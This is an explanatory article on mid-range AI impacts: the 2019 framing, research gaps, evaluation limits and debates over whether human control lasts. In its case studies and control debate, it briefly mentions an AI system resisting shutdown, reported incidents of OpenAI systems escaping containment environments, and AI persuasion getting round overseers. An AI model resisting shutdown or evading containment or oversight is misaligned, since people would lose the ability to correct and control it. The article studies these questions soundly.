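# Intermediate-scale AI impacts: how AI could transform people's capabilities, information and behaviour while humans remain in control

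## What the middle range of AI impacts is

Intermediate-scale impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) are large enough to change how a society works, but they occur while people still develop, deploy and mostly control the AI. They lie between problems with individual products, such as a biased hiring program or a self-driving car that crashes, and the possibility that AI far more capable than people escapes human control. Some writers call them mid-range or medium-term impacts.

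*Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019) gave an early statement of the idea. It introduced the papers from a summer institute that brought 80 researchers, professionals and students to Edmonton, Canada, in July 2019. Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte thought researchers had hardly studied the "large middle ground" between present-day concerns and speculation about superintelligence, where AI would bring sweeping changes to people's capabilities, information and behaviour but stay "(mostly) under human control".

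Most AI products that the public now uses run on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This lets them answer questions and write prose and software. A chatbot is a language model that replies to a user's messages in a chat window. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or access to files, to work towards a goal through many steps with little supervision.

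Capabilities, information and behaviour, the three things in the 2019 statement, each have a present-day example. Capabilities are what people can do. Google's Chrome, Ads and Search teams used a new model in 2026 to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, though the figures come from the company that sells the model. Information is what people know and where they learn it. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's ordinary search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Google's *I/O 2026*. Behaviour is what people do, including by habit. In AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, people type queries about three times as long as traditional ones, The Free Press Journal reports. Websites get the lowest levels of referrals from Google, according to Search Engine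 Journal's *Google's Q3 Earnings Call Casts Shadow Over Classic Search*, as one would expect if many readers stop at the AI's answer.

### The lower boundary: scale

*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019), written for a project on AI at the UCLA School of Law some months before the Edmonton institute, set out where the middle range begins and ends. It started from the AI products of the day, which firms sold to identifiable customers. These products supported or replaced decisions that people and organisations already made, such as drivers, pharmacists, courts and company boards. Parson and colleagues thought this pattern reflected what firms could most easily build and sell, and that nothing in the technology limited AI to such decisions. An impact enters the middle range when AI does more than support or replace them. They saw three ways this could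 happen.

AI may do a familiar job on a scale that changes what the job is. For example, one of the Edmonton working groups argued that AI could gather and condense much of the public information for the briefing notes that civil servants write for ministers, with human analysts reviewing the drafts. Used in one office, such a system is a writing aid. If every ministry relied on the same system, its developer would influence what ministers across the government read before making decisions, and the analysts would lose much of their influence. These effects match the UCLA paper's signs of a change in kind, which are that present decision-makers lose power, or that their aims and their relations with one another change.

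Nobody decides certain other outcomes today, such as the price of wheat or what counts as polite. They emerge from many people acting separately through markets, social norms or dealings between states. AI with enough reach could let somebody set such outcomes deliberately. Parson and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any present firm does. Such control might be a gain, since markets and norms produce many results that nobody wants, but people would have to settle who gets to make decisions that nobody makes now.

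AI might also do things that no person or institution can now imagine, perceive or carry out. Examples are hard to give, but one might be a political party that kept up a separate conversation with every voter in the country for years. Parties already canvass, but none has the staff for that. The UCLA paper describes how AI might influence people's behaviour and values for ends as different as healthier living, civic virtue and docility.

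Intermediate-scale impacts can be beneficial or harmful. Parson and colleagues expected the first, direct effects of AI to be mainly beneficial, because people buy products that they want, and they saw prospects of large gains in medical diagnosis, scientific research and environmental protection. They worried about larger changes because these have more effect on people who had no part in the transaction. And when a government uses AI to make public decisions, there is no market to align private choices with the public good.

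### An effect nobody chose

Navigation apps show on a small scale how individual choices add up. An app looks for the fastest route for each driver, and when the main road is full, that route may run through a residential side street. A single car taking the shortcut does the street no harm, but the app gives many drivers the same advice, and the street fills with through traffic that no driver or engineer intended. Parson and colleagues recount in their introduction to the Edmonton papers that street planners knew this effect well, but nobody connected it with navigation software until large numbers of drivers were taking the same recommended shortcuts.

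The apps chose routes almost entirely by travel time. The working group that studied them listed other values that routing affects: the character of a neighbourhood, pedestrian safety, priority for some vehicles over others, and even the traffic fines that some local governments depend on. Institutions often serve such values without stating them as goals. Programs usually need explicit goals, so Parson and colleagues suspect that automation may routinely lose the unstated ones. They give the example of armed forces, whose mission is defence but which have also long helped young people from poor backgrounds to advance by training them. If military AI raises the skills that recruits need on their first day, it will reduce this opportunity without anyone deciding to do so.

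People always had control over the traffic on the side street. Any driver could ignore the navigation app, its maker could change the routing, and the city could close the road. The working group also looked ahead to citywide systems that would manage signals, private cars, public transport and autonomous vehicles together. Such a system could keep traffic off the side street, but somebody would then have to decide whose street takes it instead, which used to be the unplanned result of thousands of separate trips.

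### The upper boundary: human control

The middle range ends where AI becomes what Parson and colleagues at UCLA call "self-directed or independently volitional". Before that point, people still have substantial control over how AI is developed and deployed. They acknowledged that how much control people have in practice may be ambiguous in a given application, and that the details matter a lot. They also wrote of AI that is "practically, or formally, under human control", though practical and formal control can be quite different.

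People have formal control of an AI system when they have the legal and technical power to direct, correct or stop it. They have effective control when they also have the knowledge, skill and independent judgement to use that power well. For example, a hospital has formal control of a diagnostic program if it has the right and the technical means to switch it off. But if its doctors have become too out of practice to notice the program's mistakes, the hospital has lost effective control, and nobody could tell this from its contracts or procedures.

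An Edmonton group that compared weapons, aviation and medicine found that human control has costs as well as benefits. A person who can intervene gives a system redundancy, helps it cope with conditions its designers did not foresee, and may be necessary for anyone to be legally and morally accountable for the result. But that person can also be careless or make mistakes, and including a person may force engineers to separate automated systems that perform better when tightly linked. The group expected the best balance to differ even among these three fields. Researchers also disagree about whether either sort of control would last through a change as large as the middle range implies.

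### Why "middle" is not a date

"Medium-term" sounds like a stretch of the calendar. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, pointed out that people sort AI into near, medium and long term along at least six dimensions:

- chronology, or the years in which the AI exists;
- feasibility, or how difficult it is to build;
- certainty, or how sure one can be that it can be built at all;
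- capability, or how sophisticated it is;
- impacts, or how much it affects the society of its time;
- urgency, or how soon it needs attention.

AI can be near-term by one of the six criteria and long-term by another. Baum's example is the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s and which the United States plans to keep in service through the 2050s. If the Air Force fitted it with the algorithms of 2020 and never updated them, the bomber would still be using AI that is near-term by the test of feasibility thirty years later. Conversely, some of the forecasts Baum collected put human-level AI within 25 years, so AI that is long-term in capability might come fairly soon. Baum also tied the labels to the vantage point of 2019 and 2020 and noted that what counts as near or medium can shift over time.

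Baum himself defined near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability, with human-level general intelligence as the threshold. He thought the UCLA definition was reasonable for questions about society and governance but had minor objections to both of its boundaries. He wrote that AI was arguably already in use on a large scale, with no clear line between near-term and medium-term scale. He also wrote that very advanced AI would not necessarily escape human control, and that some of the writing about it discusses how to keep that control.

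Both objections are fair and improve the definition. The lower boundary is a broad zone, and showing that an impact has crossed it requires evidence that some part of society now works differently, not just a count of users. The upper boundary depends on human control, so a system that outperformed people at most tasks would still have middle-range impacts if people could direct and stop it. A mediocre system that nobody could stop would fall outside the range.

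People also confuse how advanced an AI system is with how far into the future its consequences reach. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) call the first capabilities and the second impacts, and argue that simple technology can have very lasting effects. They ask, for instance, whether injustices spread by present-day algorithms could make inequality permanent, and how data-hungry applications will affect privacy norms in the long run. They also consider certainty (how well people understand a problem) and extremity (how large its effects could be), which they think explain why researchers choose the topics they do. All four are matters of degree, so the middle range is broad. It can include both a crude recommendation program that a billion people use for twenty years and a highly capable agent that only governments can afford, provided that the effect is large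 and people remain in charge.

### Three cases

When a firm buys a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the impact falls below the lower boundary of the middle range, because the firm already chose among applicants and still does. The impact can still matter, since the program may be biased and treat applicants unfairly. If most large employers buy the same program, the impact enters the middle range, even though the program itself has not changed. An applicant whom one recruiter disliked could previously try another with different preferences. When these employers all use the same ranking, an applicant who fails with one fails with the others too, and the supplier has a large say in who finds work in that occupation.

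The second case is a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult before they vote. Newspapers, relatives and campaigners have always influenced voters, but their slants differ and partly cancel out, whereas a single model's slant does not. If 200 million voters consulted the chatbot and its answers led one in 200 of them to switch to the same party, that party would gain a million votes. This case belongs in the middle range even if the answers are accurate and leave voters better informed. The developer keeps formal control because it can retrain or withdraw the chatbot, but effective control is much more doubtful, since each voter sees only their own conversation and perhaps nobody measures the combined effect.

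A system that resists shutdown is a borderline case at the upper end of the middle range. If it succeeds, people have lost formal control of it and the case lies beyond the range, even if the system is weak and affects few people. If engineers still manage to stop it, they have kept formal control, but the attempt is a warning. Such a case is plausible, since OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has admitted to several incidents in which its systems got past the limits of the closed environments meant to contain them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

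### How far the 2019 future has arrived

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after the two 2019 papers appeared. Less than four years later, the company had more than a billion active users, CTV News reports. OpenAI's chief executive said on stage that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Willison (2025) in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. By late September 2026, the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in total, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's rival app, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, a gain of 350 million in a year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

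Adding these numbers together would give a misleading total. The companies count their own users, many people use both products, and a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses. The 2.5 billion users of AI Overviews also include people who only meant to search the web.

The systems can also carry out tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called Dots, according to Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026). A user gives a Dot a goal, and it keeps working while the user is away. It has its own cloud computer with a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. It might do research, update a sales proposal or write code. Search Engine Journal reports that Google plans to add agents to its search engine that book reservations, fill in forms and make purchases. Large companies have adopted such tools quickly. Nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred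 largest American companies by revenue, were using Google's platform for building agents by mid-2026, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Only a minority of individuals use AI for this kind of work so far. Arutz Sheva, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's professional tools have about 35 million weekly users, roughly 3% of the company's total.

AI's impacts so far meet the 2019 definition only in part. Its impact on information is large enough, since a handful of companies now write answers that billions of people read. Agents that work unattended have changed what one person can get done, though so far for far fewer people. Much of the rest still looks like what Parson and colleagues regarded as the near term, in which firms sell products to identifiable customers, who use them for tasks they already had. None of the figures shows AI setting outcomes that used to emerge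 from markets or norms. User numbers measure reach, but they don't measure whether users have become better informed or more easily misled, or whether they are gaining or losing skills.

Researchers study these impacts in several ways. Some argue from general premises about whether human control would last, and others build mathematical models of what happens when many people rely on the same AI. Experimenters test AI's effects on skill, belief and attachment, often by randomly assigning people to use AI or do without it. Other researchers analyse companies' logs to see what people do with deployed systems, or study professions that adopted AI early, where they can follow effects for longer than in a laboratory. Surveys record what the public and experts think is happening or expect to happen.

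## How much this range is studied and what holds research back

In 2019, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte called the middle range neglected, based on what they saw around them rather than a count of papers. They described dozens of new programmes on AI and society and meetings seemingly every week, but few well-founded findings about how the impacts come about or how to govern them. Later counts by other researchers suggest that many people write about AI's large social effects but far fewer collect evidence on them, and that long-term studies are especially scarce.

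### What the counts show

Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind led an early count, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which sorted published tests for harms from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) into three layers. Capability tests look only at the model and its output, human-interaction tests study people using the system, and systemic tests look for effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. Capability tests made up 85.6% of the total, human-interaction tests 5.3% and systemic tests 9.1%, according to CREST's *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*. Harms to human autonomy, such as an AI system gaining a person's trust and then nudging them into unsafe behaviour, were among those with the fewest tests. Weidinger's group called its collection a snapshot and did not think it was complete.

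For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used a language model to identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts and sort them into eight topics. They treated two topics as mainly work done before deployment: alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing and evaluation. Company research increasingly concentrated on these two. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to estimate how many of the testing papers dealt substantively with AI already in use. The estimates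 ranged from 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for keywords on high-stakes subjects: medicine, finance, commerce, misinformation, accuracy, disclosure, copyright and effects on behaviour. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this measure, 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output) dealt with these subjects. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers concerned behaviour, and none of them covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

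These percentages are weaker evidence of neglect than they seem, because they are shares of all generative AI papers, many of which are about building better models. A low figure was likely whatever the state of social research. The keywords were also narrow. For medicine they were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", which would miss a paper on diagnosis that used none of those words. For behaviour they included "persuasion", "addictive" and "sycophancy" (an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user), but not "overreliance" or "companion". Strauss and colleagues also chose the eleven institutions for their work on AI, so we can infer little from the sample about research in psychology, education or medicine elsewhere.

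A review of a much wider literature found more interest in large-scale effects, but scholars had mostly studied this middle range through conceptual work. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) screened 6,655 records for *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* and kept 1,291 studies. Of these, 768 concerned well-being, defined broadly to include jobs, inequality, health and social trust. About 44% of the well-being studies dealt with systemic effects such as the concentration of power. Conceptual studies, which offered frameworks, ethical analysis or policy arguments, made up 54%, while 28% were quantitative and 18% qualitative. The conceptual share was 64% for social cohesion, which includes misinformation, surveillance and loss of trust.

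Luna Carmeno and colleagues also found that researchers had "hardly addressed" subjective well-being (how happy and satisfied people feel) or cognitive capabilities such as memory and critical thinking. The finding about well-being is firmer, because the search terms included "happiness" and "well-being" but no word for thinking, memory or skill. A study of cognition would usually turn up only if it also mentioned something like health, jobs or society. The database searches stopped at the end of 2024, although the reviewers added some later papers by following citations.

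Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made a newer count in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, searching from July to October 2025. They examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The method probably widened this gap, because they found outside studies by searching for the seven topics, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it skipped.

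This problem does not affect the trend among developers. Their average at release fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. The 2022 figure is based on only four models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they followed individual companies, including Meta, Google and Anthropic.

Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality, labour and the concentration of authority. This was sensible, because such effects depend on how people use a model and developers can hardly measure them before release. But these are the effects that would put an impact in the middle range, and a company could score 3 on all seven topics without having studied any of them.

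### Why safety tests miss slow harms

The tests developers run before releasing a model are poorly suited to harms that build up over time. In a typical test, a researcher gives the model a prompt and grades the reply. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, yet the student might come to depend on the companion and make decisions differently. Slight biases can also add up when a manager consults a model about a series of job applicants. Some behaviour, such as a model expressing human-like desires, may appear only after several exchanges, so a test with one prompt would miss it.

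The usual tests also don't account for differences between users. Researchers or paid online workers write the prompts, but a teenager, a doctor and a person in distress will use the same chatbot differently. Models' answers also vary with who the user appears to be. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models give more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English.

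Even a perfect test of a model's replies would not measure their effects on users. Only a study of people can show whether a manipulative reply changed anyone's decision, for example. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure beliefs, choices, moods and dependence directly. They report that about 9% of papers from 2021 to 2023 at AAAI and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences, involved human data. The share that studied AI's effects on people was presumably smaller, since researchers also collect human data for other purposes.

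Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that tests of the most advanced models still emphasise fixed question sets, outside graders and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They want experiments on how much more harm a person could do with a model than with ordinary tools. Such experiments would bring people into safety testing, though they concern misuse more than slow changes in ordinary users. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of standard AI tests. They criticised a reliance on one-time testing that ignores how models interact with people.

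### Disciplines and interests

Parson and colleagues thought academic training pulled researchers towards the two ends of the range. Philosophers and technical AI researchers are comfortable with speculation, so they studied superintelligence, which rewards elegant theory. Researchers in most other disciplines disapprove of speculation and want observable data, so they studied current products and historical precedents. Parson and colleagues admitted that this was "a little glib", and offered no survey of researchers or count by discipline to support it.

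The review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues supports part of this explanation. In it, 86% of studies of existential risk were conceptual, as one would expect if the subject attracts people who like theory. But the review also contains hundreds of studies of systemic effects, so scholars willing to speculate do study the middle range. The explanation accounts better for the lack of data on that range, since empirical researchers had little to observe before hundreds of millions of people used the technology.

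Baum's explanation, in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, is based on what people care about. "Presentists" favour near-term issues because they are certain and urgent, while "futurists" favour long-term issues because AI's capabilities and consequences could be extreme. The medium term might therefore fall into a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Baum's medium-term AI hypothesis holds instead that there is an intermediate period in which AI and its social issues are important from both perspectives.

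The hypothesis depends largely on whether today's techniques and social problems persist until human-level AI arrives. If they do, presentists will recognise their own concerns in the medium term, and futurists will care because that period shapes what follows. This is less likely if the medium term is very long. Baum wrote that presentists would be unlikely to take an interest if human-level AI were 500 years away.

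Baum applied the hypothesis to four subjects. He found strong support in governance institutions, which often last for decades. For example, the permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War. He found the evidence from cooperation among AI developers ambiguous, because he doubted that governments could agree on strong global rules and could not tell whether voluntary efforts would work. Armed forces looked promising because they already plan over long periods and are interested in advanced AI. For companies, he thought much would depend on whether research towards human-level AI made money along the way. Companies doing this research now sell their interim models to the public on a huge scale, which is close to what he had in mind, although large sales do not necessarily mean profits.

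Baum was arguing about what each camp ought to find important, given its values. He did not ask any presentists or futurists what they did find important, and he said that such a study was beyond the scope of his paper. The dead zone is a plausible idea, but nobody had tested it when he proposed it. It is also hard to separate from the disciplinary explanation, because both predict that empirical researchers will start studying the effects once they become visible.

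### The timing problem

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can hardly predict a technology's impacts before it is well developed, and once the impacts are apparent, it is often too late to change them. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from the University of Cambridge, applies this dilemma to AI. Research on present harms tends to be reactive. For example, widespread concern about biased algorithms followed well-publicised mistakes such as racial bias in software for parole decisions. Research on human-level AI starts early enough but rests on such broad assumptions that it gives little guidance for decisions today. The essay suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when current trends may still be informative and the impacts are not yet entrenched.

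The dilemma is a rule of thumb drawn from cases. It explains why studies of the middle range so often come either too early to have data or too late to influence design, but not why researchers would choose one topic over another. The navigation apps that filled side streets with traffic are a mild example of learning too late. The 5-to-15-year window may be too long for AI, given how quickly ChatGPT spread.

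New AI models also come out so often that studies can be out of date by the time they are published. Of the 186 model releases that Reuel and colleagues examined, 77 fell between July 2024 and June 2025. If a researcher had begun a year-long trial of a model in July 2024, many newer models would have surpassed it by the time the trial ended. Reviews have the same problem. Luna Carmeno and colleagues published a review in 2026 based on searches that ended in 2024, and they warn that findings may change as models do.

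None of these reviewers measured how often researchers give up long studies for this reason, so the explanation remains an inference from the pace of releases. It also applies more to some questions than others. A trial of how often doctors accept a chatbot's mistakes loses much of its value when the chatbot starts making different mistakes, but a trial of whether people forget how to do a task they no longer practise should stay useful for longer, because the result depends mainly on the people.

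### Data and incentives

AI companies have records of billions of conversations, but outsiders see little of them. Strauss and colleagues say the companies also keep private their logs of how people use the models, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour and the results of internal tests. Independent researchers have to rely on databases of publicly reported incidents, small or old collections of chats, and their own tests of public models. Companies publish some analyses, but they choose what to cover. For example, Anthropic used Clio, its tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, to examine people who used its own app, but left out businesses that built its models into their products.

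There is good evidence that access to company data matters. Ibrahim and colleagues point to a study of emotional well-being that combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users, which no outsider could have done without the company's cooperation. But lack of access explains only some of the missing research. A university can randomly give half of a group of volunteers a chatbot and test everyone's skills six months later without seeing any company data. If few universities have done so, money, time and academic habit are more likely reasons.

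Companies also have reasons not to study their products' impacts. Strauss and colleagues argue that publishing evidence of harm could hurt sales or invite lawsuits and regulation. The best direct evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with people at companies and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment is "a touchy subject", so companies "just don't report anything". Ten people are a small sample, but their accounts are consistent with what developers have published. Reporting on environmental costs declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had previously reported them in some detail and so were evidently able to.

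Paper counts by Strauss and colleagues allow a rough comparison of company and university research. About 1.6% of company papers studied accuracy, including made-up answers and coding errors, compared with 0.8% of university papers. Misinformation was the subject of about 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. Commercial incentives would produce this pattern, since accuracy affects how well a product sells. But only about 0.4% of papers in each group studied AI's influence on behaviour, such as through persuasion and flattery. Incentives may explain why companies study some harms more than others, but they don't explain why university researchers, who have no product to protect, studied influence on behaviour just as rarely.

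Strauss and colleagues blame ideas as well as money. They think concern about existential risk led companies, and later some university centres, to treat the model itself as the source of danger and pay less attention to the products built on it. This explanation is similar to the disciplinary one of 2019 and has the same weakness, because a count of papers can show what people worked on but not why.

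### The case against neglect

Much has changed since these counts. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues cite 13 studies on deskilling, over-reliance, weaker critical thinking and emotional dependence alone, which they describe as part of a growing body of evidence. Emotional dependence is close to the subjects on which Strauss and colleagues had found no papers up to March 2025. The two lists cover different institutions and use different terms, so comparing them doesn't show how fast research has grown, but it would now be wrong to describe the field as empty.

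Company researchers have taken part in this work. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and Hugging Face, say in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the current system of tests is insufficient for understanding how AI performs in real use. One of Ibrahim's co-authors works at OpenAI. Anthropic's research division, the Anthropic Institute, released internal data in June 2026 on models that help to build their successors, according to Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. This data concerns AI development more than changes in what ordinary people know or can do. Weyl and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft, still think that only a tiny fraction of AI spending goes towards preparing society for it, but they give no figures.

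Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluations that this institute and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, carried out with developers, but excluded those evaluations because they dealt with other dangers, for example in biosecurity. Such institutes may also study AI's effects on society, but their growth alone is weak evidence that the middle range gets more attention.

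ImpactBench combines 809 measures from 26 sets of tests, covering subjects such as learning, relationships, health and finance. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 conversations with ten leading models and had another model grade them. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for benefits and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harms. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with the grader 83.3% of the time.

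In ImpactBench, however, a language model played the user in every conversation, and each conversation lasted six turns. The 2023 review by Weidinger and her colleagues held that human-interaction tests always require human participants, so by its definition ImpactBench is still a test of capability. It can show that a model does a pupil's homework instead of explaining it, but finding out whether the pupil learns less as a result would require a trial with pupils.

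### Where evidence is still thin in late 2026

Society-wide effects have the weakest evidence relative to their importance. Reviewers found few tests of systemic effects in 2023 and mostly conceptual work on social cohesion up to 2024. The 2025 count excluded such effects. Trials with individuals are of limited help because they cannot reproduce a country in which most people ask the same few models. If an experimenter gives a chatbot to 500 people, everyone around them still gets information in other ways. This assessment of the evidence is fairly secure because it rests on both the reviews and a limit of the trial method.

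Evidence on effective control also seems thin. Weidinger's group found few tests of human autonomy in 2023, and none of the later counts covered whether doctors, officials or managers keep the skill and independence to overrule the AI they supervise. This judgement is less certain because relevant research may be in each profession's own journals, where a search for "AI safety" or "well-being" would miss it.

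Poorer countries also get less attention. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators focus on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and Luna Carmeno and colleagues list the divide between rich and poor countries among the gaps in research on inequality. The two reviews may exaggerate this neglect, because Luna Carmeno and colleagues included only studies in English, and Reuel and colleagues got few replies from developers outside Europe and North America.

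The claim that researchers rarely study skill, persuasion or attachment at all is the weakest, because it relies on narrow search terms and counts that end in 2025 or earlier. Many of the researchers who describe a gap also propose a way to fill it, such as data access, new experiments or a new set of tests, so they have some reason to emphasise it. A count of human trials through 2026 might well show that short-term effects on individuals are no longer neglected, but it could not show this for effects that take a decade to appear, because ChatGPT is only four years old.

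## Arguments over whether human control would last

Researchers have little evidence on whether people keep effective control of the AI they supervise, so they mostly argue from general premises. They disagree about how quickly AI will change institutions and about why institutions serve people. The second disagreement probably matters more, because a society could lose control slowly as well as suddenly.

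### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the best-known case that people can stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet. It may transform society, but they see it as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI helps or harms people when they use it. Inventing a more capable model does neither by itself.
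2. Several steps lie between an invention and its widespread use, and the later steps depend on people and institutions that change slowly.
3. Many limits on what an AI system can do, such as regulation, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.
4. People will therefore have decades in which to shape AI's effects, and many points at which to do so.

In a conference talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave an example of each step. The invention is the language model, and the innovation is a product that uses it, such as a code editor. Early adopters then make simple apps for themselves. In the last step, adaptation, habits and organisations change, and better models do little to speed this up. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan and Kapoor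 also point out that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened, because their owners first had to rearrange whole production lines.

The two therefore separate deployment, which gives people access to AI, from diffusion, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the first of these models came out. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

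Slow adoption would give people time, but it would not guarantee that they keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can control an AI system without first aligning it, and that controlling it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An organisation can audit the system, monitor it and add fail-safes. They also think that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They say a reader could accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety.

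In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens disputes that humans can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. The incidents in which OpenAI's systems got past the limits of their closed environments support this objection, since containment is among the simplest forms of control. They show that containment sometimes fails, but not that better measures would also fail.

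A more basic objection is to the comparison with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains. If machines take over the thinking too, it is unclear what people would move to. The example of electrification doesn't resolve this, because electric motors could not do the work of the managers who decided where to put them. I think this is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it applies even if adoption takes fifty years.

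Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that excelled at persuasion could get round human overseers without breaking any technical barrier. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought human forecasters close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, so people with AI will improve too. This answer is weaker for persuasion, because the person an AI is trying to persuade may have no tools at hand.

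### The argument against the pace of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough in AI capabilities should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they forecast AI's impacts, not its capabilities. Evidence that the slow steps between new capabilities and their impacts have become fast would count against their view.

User numbers have grown faster than they implied. They discounted ChatGPT's growth in its first two months as curiosity among early adopters, and noted that the app apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. But ChatGPT's weekly users have since passed a billion. By their definition, this is still mostly deployment. Only a small minority of those users have taken up OpenAI's professional tools, which fits their view that access is wide but use for demanding work is much narrower. Google's platform for building agents has reached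 most of the largest American companies, but that count would include a company running one small trial as well as one that had reorganised around agents.

Their argument is weakest for software and AI development. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Anthropic's data on models that help to build their successors, and Google's faster coding with a new model, came within about a year. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposed a stricter test for a break with past technology: systems must materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. Models that assist engineers do not meet that test, but it is no longer accurate to say that the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

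Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, though they expect outside bottlenecks to remain even then. AI companies face fewer of these bottlenecks than hospitals do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated real-world use, but a company that uses AI on its own code gets that use without waiting for anyone else to adapt. Capabilities could therefore advance a long way while most institutions changed slowly, and the officials supervising AI would have less time to learn than the forty years of electrification suggest.

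### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, suppose that AI advances in small steps and that no AI system ever tries to seize power. They argue that people could lose control anyway:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
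2. AI will take over more of this work and thought, because firms and governments that insist on human involvement will lose ground to rivals that do not.
3. As these systems need people less, people will find them harder to steer, and the systems will have less reason to serve them.
4. A system that has drifted away from people's interests can pull the others after it.
5. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to influence what happens to them.

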